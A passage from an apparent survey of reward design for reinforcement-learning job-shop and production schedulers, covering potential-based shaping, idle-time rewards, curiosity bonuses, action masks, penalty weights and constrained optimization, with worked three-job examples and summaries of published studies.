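In the three-job example, a policy that still chooses at random might produce the order ACB. Its makespan of 11 is slightly better than the average of 11.5, so REINFORCE makes the policy more likely both to start with A and to follow A with C. Starting with A is right, but following it with C adds two units to the makespan, because ABC takes only 9. The policy needs more runs, including some of ABC, to correct this mistake.

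A dense reward, given after every decision, should make this easier. But the program then maximizes the total of those rewards, which may rank schedules differently than the makespan does. *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing* (2026) lists a simple reward from the literature, the negative of the partial schedule's makespan after each action. For ABC, the partial schedules end at 5, 8 and 9, so the total is −22. For ACB, they end at 5, 6 and 11, which also gives −22, although ACB takes two units longer. BCA scores better than BAC, at −26 against −27, although BAC finishes earlier.

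### Shaping with a potential

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to make learning easier, but it can also teach the wrong behavior. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal and received extra reward for progress. It learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward, and found a form that avoids them. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

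$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a schedule with $T$ decisions, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is a constant. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the other term vanishes if the process runs forever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Schedules end, so the designer has to handle that term, most simply by setting the potential of every finished schedule to zero. Shaping then adds the same amount to every policy's total, so the best policy stays the best. A step inside a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains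 that no policy can raise its total by looping.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the problem. The designer often has such knowledge in scheduling. For example, the total processing time is the same in every schedule of a job shop.

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that Q-learning with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as Q-learning without shaping whose value estimates start at the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess at the values, which training corrects.

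A perfect guess would solve the credit assignment problem. In the three-job example, the best makespan still reachable is 9 at the start, and 9, 11 or 12 after choosing A, B or C first. If the potential is minus this number and there is no discounting, the first choice immediately earns 0, −2 or −3. In the sequence ACB, the penalty of 2 comes when C is chosen second, which is the mistake. But computing this potential requires solving the instance, so practical systems need an estimate that takes less computation.

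### The change in a lower bound

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of reward as Xiao and colleagues, based on a lower bound on the makespan. For each scheduled operation, they take its finishing time. For each unscheduled one, they take the time at which it would finish if its job never had to wait for a machine again. The bound $H(s)$ is the largest of these numbers, and the reward for a decision is

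$$R_t = H(s_t) - H(s_{t+1}).$$

When every operation has its place, the bound equals the makespan. Without discounting, the rewards therefore add up to

$$\sum_t R_t = H(s_0) - C_{\max}.$$

This total ranks schedules in the same order as the makespan does, because the reward equals the sparse reward $-C_{\max}$ plus a potential-based shaping term whose potential is $-H$, set to zero at the end of the episode.

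In the three-job example the bound starts at 6, and the rewards for four of the orders are as follows.

| Order | First job | Second job | Third job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| ACB | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| BAC | 0 | −4 | −1 | −5 |
| CAB | 0 | −3 | −3 | −6 |

The rewards add up to the correct totals, but individual rewards give little information about individual decisions. The first job earns 0 whichever job it is. In ACB, the whole penalty falls on the third decision, when B was the only job left to choose. The algorithm still has to attribute the penalty to earlier decisions.

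How much the dense reward helps depends on the algorithm. The simplest form of REINFORCE weights every decision's gradient by the same total reward. This total differs from the sparse reward only by a constant, so the updates are identical if the baseline is the average result for the instance. The dense reward helps when an algorithm credits each decision only with the rewards that follow it. From decision $t$ onward, these rewards add up to $H(s_t) - C_{\max}$, so the bound $H(s_t)$ acts as a baseline that adapts to the partial schedule. PPO's critic would eventually learn such a baseline anyway, but a good bound reduces how much it has to learn.

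Discounting makes the total reward depend on when delays occur, as well as on the makespan. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 225 decisions, an increase in the bound at the last decision reduces the total about a tenth as much as the same increase at the first, so a policy gains by postponing delays as well as by avoiding them. In the small example, only extreme discounting changes the winner, with ACB overtaking ABC once $\gamma$ falls below 0.5. Using the full formula, with $H(s_t) - \gamma H(s_{t+1})$ as the reward, fixes the problem. The discounted total is then $H(s_0) - \gamma^T C_{\max}$, which ranks schedules correctly because they all take the same number of decisions.

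*Scalable Production Scheduling* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that this kind of shaping matters in practice. It combines a potential-based dense reward with a final reward. Training under the same set-up with only the final reward failed to converge reliably.

### Work scheduled minus idle time

Tassel, Gebser and Schekotihin (2021), in *A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling*, reward busy machines. When the policy schedules an operation $a$ with processing time $p_a$, it receives

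$$R(s,a) = p_a - \sum_{m}\mathrm{empty}_m(s,s'),$$

where $\mathrm{empty}_m(s,s')$ is the time that machine $m$ stands idle between the two states.

They write that maximizing this reward is different from minimizing the makespan, though closely related, and as evidence they plot the two during training, where one falls as the other rises. In fact the relation can be exact. Let $P$ be the total processing time of all operations and $M$ the number of machines. Up to the makespan, each machine is either working or idle, so the total idle time is $M C_{\max} - P$. If the rewards count all of it, without discounting, they add up to

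$$P - (M C_{\max} - P) = 2P - M C_{\max}.$$

$P$ and $M$ are fixed for an instance, so this total ranks schedules exactly as the makespan does.

Their definition meets most of the conditions. It covers every machine and all idle time between states, and they set the discount factor to 1. They also divide each reward by the length of the longest operation, which doesn't affect the ranking within an instance. The definition doesn't specify whether the last transition runs until the last operation finishes. However, the environment moves the clock forward whenever it can't allocate another job, which suggests that the transition does run until then.

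In the three-job example, the total reward depends on which idle time is counted. The table gives the total when the count includes all idle time, only idle time before the last operation starts, or only gaps between two operations on the same machine.

| Order | Makespan | All idle time | Until last start | Gaps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 9 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| ACB | 11 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| BAC | 11 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
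| BCA | 12 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| CAB | 12 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| CBA | 14 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

Only the full count follows the makespan. Stopping the count at the last start ranks BCA ahead of BAC, although BCA takes longer. Counting only the gaps ranks CAB equal to ABC, because it ignores the four time units that machine 2 waits for its first job.

Discounting causes a different problem here. Suppose one machine has to run two operations, which take 10 units and 1 unit of time. Either order takes 11 units with no idle time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, running the long one first earns $10 + 0.9 = 10.9$, while running the short one first earns $1 + 9 = 10$. The reward therefore favors running long operations early, even though both orders finish at the same time.

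Even with the full count, the penalty doesn't always fall on the right decision. If several jobs can start at the same moment, the clock moves only after the last allocation, so that decision receives the whole penalty for the idle time that follows. Tassel and colleagues reduce the problem by using returns over several steps.

They trained a separate policy on each test instance for ten minutes and kept the best schedule it found. On ten of Taillard's 30 × 20 instances, the average makespan was 2,203, compared with 2,449 for the most-work-remaining rule, 2,604 for the policy of Zhang and colleagues, and 2,058 for OR-Tools. These results don't show that idle time makes a better reward than a lower bound, because Zhang's policy had trained on other, randomly generated instances, and because the new environment forbids some choices that are likely to be bad. That restriction alone makes a large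 difference, since the most-work-remaining rule averaged 3,193 in Zhang's tests and 2,449 here.

### When dropping part of the reward is harmless

Some designers leave things out of the reward because the policy can't influence them. Cunha and Chaimowicz (2021), in *On the impact of MDP design for Reinforcement Learning agents*, did this for a scheduler of computing jobs. They wanted a low average slowdown, which is the time from a job's submission to its completion divided by its running time. The original reward subtracted $1/t$ per time step for every job in the system, where $t$ is the job's running time. Their reduced version subtracts this only for the jobs that the policy can currently choose, which are the first ten in the queue.

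Leaving running jobs out of the penalty is harmless if every job finishes and there is no discounting, because a job that runs for $t$ steps would add exactly 1 in total while it runs, whenever it starts. But leaving out the jobs waiting beyond the tenth place can reward the policy for delaying long jobs. When the policy starts a job, another moves up into the first ten and begins to add to the penalty. A long job adds little per step, so the policy can gain by leaving it waiting in the first ten to keep out a short job that would add more.

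Tests on ten simulated clusters combined the reduced reward with a more compact state and the removal of time steps that offered no real choice. The combination did significantly better than the original design on five clusters and significantly worse on one, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Comparing rewards on one instance

*Reward Shaping for Job Shop Scheduling* (Nasuta, Kemmerling et al., 2023) introduces a configurable environment for comparing sparse and dense rewards. No reward was best on all instances, but dense rewards based on machine utilization tended to give shorter makespans than the sparse reward that targets makespan.

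Two years later, Nasuta, Kemmerling and colleagues (2025) compared some of those results with new ones in *Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning for Job Shop Scheduling*. All the results are for Fisher and Thompson's 10 × 10 instance, whose best makespan is 930. The sparse reward, given at the end of each episode, is minus the makespan divided by a lower bound.

| Reward | After 2.5 million steps | After 4 million steps |
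|---|---|---|
| Work minus idle time (Tassel) | 975 | – |
| Utilization of the partial schedule | 1,147 | – |
| Sparse, 2023 run | 1,216 | – |
| Sparse, 2025 run | 1,132 | 1,120 |
| Sparse plus moderate curiosity | 1,070 | 1,065 |
| Sparse plus strong curiosity | 1,153 | 1,158 |

The reward of Tassel and colleagues gave a far better result than the others, but it was used in their time-based environment, while the others were used in an environment that represents the shop as a graph. In the graph environment, the dense reward did 69 units better than the 2023 run of the sparse reward and 15 units worse than the 2025 run. Different training settings therefore mattered more than the density of the reward. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may also have affected the results.

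The utilization reward also has a flaw that may have hurt its performance. After each decision, it divides the work scheduled so far by the product of the number of machines and the current makespan. This ratio ranks job orders correctly when the schedule is complete, but the program maximizes the sum of the ratios over all steps. In the three-job example, counting the ratio once per job, BCA earns 1.85 and BAC earns 1.78, so the longer schedule again gets the higher total reward.

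### Rewards for curiosity

The last two rows of the table include a curiosity reward, which is unrelated to scheduling. The program receives this reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that it explores more while the real reward is still far off. The version that did best here, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, uses a neural network to predict the next state and gives an extra reward proportional to the square of the network's error.

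On a 6 × 6 instance, curiosity made no difference. The extra rewards were ten to a hundred times smaller than the real ones and amounted to noise. On the 10 × 10 instance, the team switched curiosity off after two million of the four million steps. Compared with training without curiosity, moderate curiosity shortened the makespan by 55 units. Strong curiosity lengthened it by 38 units because the program kept exploring at the expense of the schedule. Nasuta and colleagues conclude that curiosity gives only marginal improvements for the extra computation, and that rewards based on machine utilization are more promising.

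While active, a curiosity reward changes the program's goal, since a surprising schedule can receive more reward than a short one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method called PIES, which restores the original goal by shrinking the curiosity reward to zero during training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) instead rewrites the curiosity reward in potential form to restore the goal.

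### A sparse reward with a steeper slope

Samsonov, Kemmerling and colleagues (2021), in *Manufacturing Control in Job Shop Environments with Reinforcement Learning*, rejected intermediate rewards because they found it hard to define any that matched the objective. They changed the shape of the final reward instead. If a schedule has makespan $T$ and the best known is $T_{\text{opt}}$, the reward is

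$$r = 1000 \cdot 1.025^{-(T - T_{\text{opt}})}.$$

An optimal schedule earns a reward of 1,000, one that is 10 units longer earns 781, and one that is 50 units longer earns 291. The first unit of delay lowers the reward by 24 points, but an extra unit at around 50 units of delay lowers it by only about 7. The steeper slope near the optimum is meant to keep the program improving there, where a linear reward would barely distinguish schedules.

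A shorter schedule of the same instance always earns more, so the best schedule doesn't change, but a policy whose schedules are longer on average can earn a higher average reward. A policy that is always 10 units above the optimum earns 781, while one that is optimal half the time and 21 units above the optimum otherwise averages 798. This reward can therefore push a network that can't be optimal on every instance to do very well on some and poorly on others.

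The team trained policies on 900 random 6 × 6 instances and tested them on 50 new ones, repeating the training with ten random seeds. The policies' average optimality gap was 4.5% smaller than the shortest-processing-time rule's, and this advantage was statistically significant in eight of the ten runs. The policies found an optimal schedule in 6% of cases, while the rule never did, but both had a worst gap of 39%. One would expect this pattern from such a reward, though the study didn't test a linear reward for comparison.

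The formula depends on the unit of time. The operations in this study lasted 1 to 11 units. On a job shop with an optimal makespan of 2,000, a schedule 10% longer would earn only 7 points out of 1,000, and shortening it slightly would barely change the reward. Training also requires a reference makespan for every instance, which the team computed with CP-SAT. Samsonov and colleagues suggest using Laterre's ranked reward to avoid the need for these reference values.

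### Replacing idle time on an appliance line

Even a dense penalty can arrive too late on a real production line. Müller, Grumbach and Kattenstroth (2024) scheduled a household appliance line in which one station builds eight types of pre-product and stores them in a buffer of limited size. Four assembly stations take what they need from the buffer. The policy chooses which type to build next. The firm's first goal is to never let the assembly stations stand idle, and its second is to spend little effort switching between types.

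A weighted penalty for idle time and set-up effort is the obvious reward, but idle time occurs only when the buffer runs out of some type, after the policy has made many other choices since the bad one. The team therefore replaced idle time with two earlier signals. The first is criticality, the quantity of a type needed in the next 24 hours divided by the time until its stock runs out. The second is a penalty whenever that time falls below 30 minutes. According to the follow-up study by Müller, Grumbach and Sabatelli (2024), *Smaller Batches, Bigger Gains?*, this change made the problem much easier to learn, and the resulting policy beat a genetic algorithm.

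The warning signs can appear without idle time, as the follow-up study shows. It trained ten policies for each of several batch sizes and adjusted the rewards to make the totals comparable. With batches of 50, the plans had an average total reward of −319 and a set-up effort of 228. With batches of 20, the total reward was lower, at −362, but the set-up effort was only 191. All these plans had zero idle time, so the lower set-up effort made the plans with batches of 20 better for the firm. Their stocks ran lower, which reduced the reward but did no harm.

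With batches of 10, training failed more seriously. The policy learned to fill the buffer with unneeded products until the line locked up and the simulation ended early. Every term in the reward is negative, so stopping sooner reduced the total penalty. Penalties for actual idle time and set-ups would have had the same flaw, unless the designer also penalized the idle time that a blocked line causes during the rest of the week. The team tried introducing the set-up penalty in five steps, but nine out of ten policies still drifted away from the intended behavior.

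### Local and global rewards for several agents

Some systems divide the decisions among several agents, which are either separate learned policies or copies of one policy. Credit assignment then involves working out which agent deserves the credit as well as which decision.

Pol, Baer and colleagues (2021), in *Global Reward Design for Cooperative Agents to Achieve Flexible Production Control*, studied a plant with six machines around a circular conveyor. Three agents, which share one neural network, each guide one product through four operations, and two machines can perform each operation. The original design gave each agent a local reward: 2 points for entering a suitable machine, minus 0.1 for every time step in machines, in queues or on the conveyor. If an agent makes no invalid moves, and without discounting, its rewards add up to

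$$8 - 0.1 \times \text{its own finishing time}.$$

An agent with this reward takes the fastest machine for itself, even if another product needs that machine more.

The team tried two remedies. The first was a sparse global reward that gives all three agents 8 − 0.1 × makespan at the end. The formula is almost the same as before, but it uses the finishing time of the slowest product instead of the agent's own. This reward matches the objective, but it doesn't separate the effect of an agent's own choices from the effect of the others' choices. To make it work, the team had to mask invalid actions and use eligibility traces, which pass the final reward back to earlier decisions.

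The second remedy kept the local rewards for the first half of training. In the second half, the program multiplied the positive ones by a factor that depended on the makespan, ranging from 0.8 for a bad schedule to 3 for one that reached an estimated lower bound. In an earlier version, the factor could fall close to 0, so entering a machine brought almost no reward. In some tests of that version, the products circled on the conveyor without ever entering a machine.

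In ten test scenarios, the combined reward shortened the average makespan by about 10% compared with local rewards alone. Makespan improved in six scenarios, by up to 25%, stayed the same in one and got slightly worse in three. Training for just as long on local rewards brought no improvement, so the extra training did not cause the gain. The sparse global reward did about as well and took much less work to design. After 15 minutes of computing, simulated annealing was still 6% better than the best agents, but the agents needed only seconds.

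The schedules show that part of the gain came from cooperation. In one scenario built to test this, an agent switched to two slower machines, which let another finish almost 15 time steps earlier. In other cases, the agents only found better routes for themselves. Pol and colleagues expect the sparse reward to work less well on larger problems, where longer schedules make it harder to credit individual actions.

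### Which rewards change the schedule

A designer can check a dense reward by summing it over a complete schedule, with the same discounting as in training. If the total is a constant minus a positive multiple of the makespan, the reward can speed up learning without changing which schedule is best. The same check works for any other objective.

| Reward | Does it keep the best schedule? |
|---|---|
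| Change in a lower bound, no discounting | Yes |
| Work minus all idle time, no discounting | Yes |
| Either of these with simple discounting | Not always |
| Makespan or utilization of each partial schedule | Not always |
| Steeper final reward | Yes, but it changes the priorities between instances |
| Curiosity | Not while it is switched on |
| Warning signs in place of idle time | Not always |
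| Local rewards for several agents | Not always |

A reward that passes this check has the right optimal policy, but training on a large job shop rarely reaches that policy. Tassel and colleagues' reward ranks schedules correctly if it counts all idle time, yet they found that longer training didn't help because PPO was stuck in a local optimum. When one network is trained on many instances, the factor that multiplies the makespan in the total reward also matters. For Tassel's reward, summed without discounting, this factor is the number of machines divided by the length of the longest operation. A network trained on a mix of shops would therefore earn more reward for saving an hour in a shop with twenty machines than in one with five, if their longest operations were equal.

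## Real-world constraints as rules, penalties and rewards

A factory schedule has to respect more than the order of operations. Orders have due dates, machines need set-ups between products, some materials spoil if they wait too long, and a job may need a crew that is busy elsewhere. Designers build such constraints into a learned scheduler in four main ways:

- An action mask removes forbidden actions before the policy or the search chooses.
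- Correction lets the policy choose freely, then replaces a forbidden choice before the shop carries it out.
- A penalty allows the violation but subtracts something from the reward.
- An adjustable multiplier is a penalty whose weight the training program raises or lowers until violations stay within a set limit.

Set-ups often need no rule, penalty or reward. If the simulation adds the set-up time to the machine's clock, a schedule with many set-ups is longer. A separate term is useful only when a set-up uses something besides time, such as material or effort.

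### Action masks

To mask a policy network's forbidden actions, the program sets their outputs to a very large negative number before converting all the outputs to probabilities. If a policy gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the mask removes A, then B gets 0.75 and C gets 0.25. For Q-learning, *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) similarly sets the estimated values of infeasible actions to minus infinity, so the program never picks one.

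A mask prevents every forbidden action, in training and in operation, as long as its rule is correct. It also makes learning faster. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared masks with penalties in a simple strategy game, where larger maps have more invalid actions. With a mask, the program solved the task in about 12% of the training time on maps of every size. Penalties worked well on 4 × 4 maps but not on larger ones. On a 10 × 10 map, a program with a small penalty took 3.43% of its training time to find its first reward, compared with 0.06% for a program with a mask.

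The same study tested a shortcut that removes invalid actions when the program chooses what to do, but trains the policy as if those actions had been available. This gave good scores, but the policy changed so abruptly between updates that training became unstable.

Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, object that a policy trained with a mask never learns the rule, so it always needs the mask. They use an ordinary mask for outside events such as machine breakdowns. For the fixed rules of the shop, they test lowering the probabilities of invalid actions during training so that the policy learns the rules itself. In the strategy game results, policies trained with a mask got worse without it but still did much better than policies trained with penalties, which suggests the problem is real but limited.

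Masks work best for conditions that the program can check when it makes a decision, such as whether enough crew members are free. A due date is harder to enforce with a mask, because the violation may come many decisions after the one that caused it. In the three-job example, C is late unless it goes first, so a mask would have to allow only C as the first job. In a large shop, checking whether a due date is still achievable can be as hard as solving the instance. If C, which needs 5 time units, were due at time 4, no order could meet the date, so the mask would remove every action.

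A maximum waiting time is different because it can be exceeded even when every choice was allowed. A mask can stop the program from starting the wrong job, but it can't free a machine for an order that has almost reached its limit.

### Masks that contain advice

Some masks also remove actions that are possible but unwise. In a car plant's paint shop, cars wait in several lanes, and every change of color costs money. *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (2025) proves that whenever a car of the current color is available, taking it out is an optimal action. A mask can therefore force this choice without making the best achievable solution worse.

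Most rules of thumb have no such proof. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) tests similar masks on the paint shop and two other problems. According to *Production Cell Operation Optimization by Reinforcement Learning* (Pálvölgyi, Viharos and colleagues, 2026), that study found that masks based on suboptimal rules can make a policy worse.

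Pálvölgyi's team worked on a production cell at an Opel plant in Hungary, where two handling units move parts between machines. At first, an infeasible choice changed nothing in the cell and brought a large penalty. Three standard algorithms trained this way could not finish a single product within the test period, but a version of PPO with a mask could.

The team then compared three masks. One allowed every feasible action, another followed the plant's existing control rules, and a hybrid allowed the action chosen by those rules plus two other feasible ones. The hybrid trained best, but its output was only 82% of what the plant's own rules achieved. Its average reward was 59, against 41.5 for the mask that followed those rules, so the reward was apparently a poor measure of output. The reward had several parts, including points for busy machines and successful transfers.

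### Correcting the chosen action

Like a mask, correction guarantees that the shop never carries out forbidden actions, but the policy can keep proposing them. Kuhnle, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *Designing an adaptive production control system using reinforcement learning*, used correction for a transport unit in a simulated part of a chip factory. When the policy chose an impossible move, it received no reward and had to choose again. After six impossible choices in a row, the program made the unit wait.

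At the start of training, the policies made 150 to 300 impossible choices per 100 valid moves. When they received a reward after each move, this rate fell to between 0.09 and 0.25. When they received a reward only after every hundredth valid move, some policies made only impossible choices for more than a million steps. The correction kept the simulation running but gave the policies no information about which moves were possible.

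Correction can also give credit to the wrong action. Suppose a policy in the three-job example starts with B, a rule replaces B with C, and the schedule ends as CAB. If the program trains on the policy's original choice, it makes B more likely, although C produced the result. This does no harm while the rule stays in place, but the policy comes to depend on the rule. Recording C instead avoids this mistake, but the policy doesn't learn that B was forbidden.

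### The penalty weight in the three-job example

With a penalty, the program can still choose any action, but violations lower the reward. In the three-job example, the cost is the makespan plus $w$ times C's tardiness. Only three of the six orders can ever have the lowest cost:

| Order | Cost | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | $9 + 4w$ | $w$ is below 2/3 |
| ACB | $11 + w$ | $w$ is between 2/3 and 1 |
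| CAB | 12 | $w$ is above 1 |

As the lateness weight rises, the best schedule changes in jumps. Raising the weight from 0.7 to 0.95 has no effect, but once it passes 1, job C is on time and the makespan is one unit longer. At 0.9, the program delivers C late every time, even though the reward penalizes lateness.

The thresholds also depend on the instance. If C were due at time 6 instead of 5, ACB would deliver it on time, and any weight above 2/3 would be enough. A weight of 0.8 therefore delivers C on time when it is due at 6, but late when it is due at 5. A weight that worked on a few test instances doesn't guarantee on-time delivery in general.

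Some reasonable compromises are not optimal at any weight. Suppose an extra set-up lengthened ACB from 11 to 11.5 units. ACB would still be shorter than CAB and deliver C earlier than ABC. But it would beat ABC only at weights above 0.83 and CAB only at weights below 0.5, and no weight meets both conditions.

A very large weight makes learning harder. With $w = 100$, costs range from 12 to 611. CAB and CBA both deliver C on time, and their makespans differ by two units, which is only 0.3% of that range. With $w = 1.1$, the same difference is 36% of the new range. A value network trained with the large weight would learn to avoid lateness but might barely distinguish a short on-time schedule from a long one.

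*VAM* (2026), a study of chess, describes the extreme case, in which a move outside the permitted set incurs a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. With a finite penalty, this is a soft constraint. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives forbidden moves zero probability, as a mask would. But a mask excludes these moves from the first step of training, while a policy has to learn to avoid them from the penalty.

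### A limit with an adjustable multiplier

Managers can usually say how much lateness they will accept more easily than what a unit of lateness is worth. A constrained Markov decision process uses such a limit directly. It keeps the reward and the violations apart and looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the average total reward, $J_C$ is the average total violation, such as tardiness, and $d$ is the limit. The usual training method maximizes $J_R - \lambda (J_C - d)$ and regularly adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ by

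$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier acts as a penalty weight. It rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it.

In the three-job example, let the reward be minus the makespan, the limit on C's tardiness 0 and the step size 0.12. Suppose the program finds the best schedule after each adjustment. With $\lambda = 0$ it chooses ABC, and C is 4 units late, so the multiplier rises to 0.48. ABC is still the best schedule, so the multiplier rises again, to 0.96. Now ACB is best, with C one unit late, and the multiplier rises to 1.08. This is above the threshold of 1, which nobody had to know in advance, so the program chooses CAB, C is on time and the multiplier stops rising.

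The limit applies to average tardiness, so individual schedules can exceed it. If the firm accepts an average tardiness of 0.5, the best policy uses ACB and CAB half the time each. Its average makespan is 11.5 and its average tardiness is 0.5, but C is late in half of the schedules. A simple program may switch back and forth between the two orders as the multiplier moves above and below 1, rather than settle on this mixture.

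The policy can also break the limit freely early in training, before the multiplier has risen. This is harmless in a simulation but would do harm in a working factory. Training can be difficult too, because the reward keeps changing. Mandhane and colleagues gave up on adjusting a penalty weight for video compression.

### When the reward changes after training

A firm may want to change a penalty weight after training, for example because it has lost a customer over late deliveries. A tree search with rollouts, like the supercomputer scheduler of Kurkure and colleagues, can apply the new weight at the next decision. Each rollout gives a makespan and a tardiness, so the program only has to combine them using the new weight.

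A value network trained with the old weight is out of date. Suppose the network learned perfectly with $w = 0.5$, and the firm then raises the weight to 1.1. The table shows the lowest cost still reachable after each possible first job.

| First job | Old network's estimate | True cost with $w = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11.0 | 12.1 |
| B | 13.5 | 15.3 |
| C | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The old network still ranks A first, although C is now better. More simulations don't help if every estimate comes from this network. The policy network is also out of date, but a search that scores its rollouts with the new weight can eventually overcome its bad prior.

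One remedy is to have the network predict the makespan and the tardiness separately and apply the weight afterward. This helps, but the predictions are still based on the old policy making the remaining decisions. Suppose the firm raises the weight from 0.5 to only 0.8. The old policy would follow A with B, for a makespan of 9 and a tardiness of 4, so the estimated cost of starting with A is now 12.2. The estimate for starting with C is 12, so C appears better. But the best order is ACB, at 11.8, which the estimate for A misses because the old policy would not follow A with C.

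A firm that expects its priorities to change can train one network on many different weights and give it the current weight as an input. Otherwise, the firm has to retrain the network when its priorities change. It can reuse much of the old data by recalculating the rewards if the program stored the makespan and tardiness of past schedules. Adding potential-based shaping doesn't require retraining, because it changes the value of each state by a known amount that a designer can correct for.

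### 117 rewards for one shop floor

A change in the reward can affect a trained policy less predictably than it affects the best schedule in a small example. Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Production Planning and Control*, tested 117 reward functions on a single problem, in which a maker of special machinery sets up and tests each new machine on a shop floor with 24 fields. Each machine occupies one, two or four fields until the work is finished. The policy, trained with PPO, goes through the orders one by one and chooses a place and a start date for each. If it chooses an occupied field or an impossible date, the schedule stays the same and it has to choose again.

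The firm mainly wanted to shorten the wait between a machine's arrival and the start of work, but also to deliver more orders on time. The team began with a simple reward and changed one feature at a time. They tested each policy on five sets of 30 real orders, with ten schedules per set. The rewards in the table use waiting times scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Reward | Average wait (days) | On time (%) |
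|---|---|---|
| Worst published results | 42.3 | 13.5 |
| Starting point: three fixed levels of reward | 16.3 | 42.7 |
| (1 − waiting time) squared | 16 | 48 |
| (1 − average waiting time) cubed | 12.8 | 49.5 |

Strong penalties for forbidden choices made the schedules much worse. Forbidden choices did no damage in this set-up, because the program had the policy choose again. The penalties probably shifted training away from reducing waiting times and towards avoiding errors that the program already corrected. Adding a reward at the end of the schedule also made the results worse, as did widening the reward range from 0–1 to 0–16.

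The reward that led to the best on-time delivery was based on waiting time and did not include due dates. Orders that start sooner also finish sooner, and waiting time gives the policy feedback on every order, including those that would be on time anyway. However, the researchers also changed the policy's inputs to match each reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

The gain from 42.7% to 49.5% reflects the value of careful reward design better than the much larger gap between the best and worst rewards. Even that gain may be overstated, because the team chose the best of 117 rewards using the same five sets of orders used to report its results. About half the orders were still late, and the study compares the policies only with one another, not with a dispatching rule or a solver.

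### Moving orders in or out

Kuhnle and colleagues studied how reward weights affect a policy's behavior. Their simulated transport unit serves eight machines and carries one order at a time. It can bring a new order to a machine or take a finished one away. Some of their rewards gave different values to these two kinds of move. Others depended on how busy the machines were or on how long the transported order had waited.

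The table shows results for a slow transport unit, averaged over three runs. "Mostly removals" means that the reward for taking an order away was weighted three times as heavily as the reward for bringing one in. Waiting times are in the simulation's own units.

| Reward or rule | Machine utilization (%) | Average wait | Orders in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward for bringing orders in | 66.5 | 139.2 | 18.4 |
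| Fixed reward, equal for both | 64.3 | 97.5 | 10.0 |
| Fixed reward for taking orders away | 60.3 | 73.4 | 5.7 |
| Utilization, equal for both | 82.0 | 88.1 | 11.2 |
| Utilization, mostly removals | 77.1 | 69.4 | 4.8 |
| Waiting time, equal for both | 53.7 | 80.0 | 7.7 |
| Waiting time, mostly removals | 51.5 | 71.8 | 4.2 |
| First in, first out | 69.0 | 81.8 | 6.9 |
| Nearest job first | 81.7 | 92.2 | 12.3 |

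With fixed rewards, policies rewarded only for deliveries to machines filled the system with orders, while those rewarded only for removals kept it nearly empty and halved the average wait. These policies still made the unrewarded moves, because they could not keep earning rewards otherwise.

The utilization reward with extra weight on removals gave the shortest wait, shorter even than the two rewards based on waiting time. It also kept the machines much busier than those two rewards did. It was better than first in, first out on both measures.

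Kuhnle's team then combined utilization and waiting time in a weighted sum. As the weight on waiting time rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.75, the average wait rose from 91.4 to 91.7 and 97.7, and utilization fell from 80.4% to 66.5%. Under exact optimization, putting more weight on a goal can never make the best schedule worse on that goal, so the longer waits point to a problem with the training or the reward. With a faster transport unit and larger buffers, more weight on waiting time did shorten the wait.

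The team could not identify the exact cause. The reward may have counted only the waiting time of the order being moved. An order left in a buffer would then add no penalty, so the policy could get a higher reward by moving newer orders and leaving the old ones behind.

### Rewarding the least urgent choice

In chip production, some steps must begin within a limited time after the previous one, or the wafers may need rework or become defective. Altenmüller, Stüker and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement learning for an intelligent and autonomous production control of complex job-shops*, simulated a shop with ten machines and two products, where about 30% of the operations had such limits. For an order with time limit $TC$ that has waited for a time $\tau$, they define the urgency ratio

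$$UR = \max\left(\frac{TC - \tau}{TC},\ -1\right).$$

The ratio is 1 when the order has just finished its previous step, 0 when the limit runs out, and −1 once it has waited at least twice the limit. A natural rule is to pick the order with the lowest ratio. The team instead rewarded the policy for picking orders with plenty of time left:

$$r = 2 \cdot 5^{(UR+1)/2}.$$

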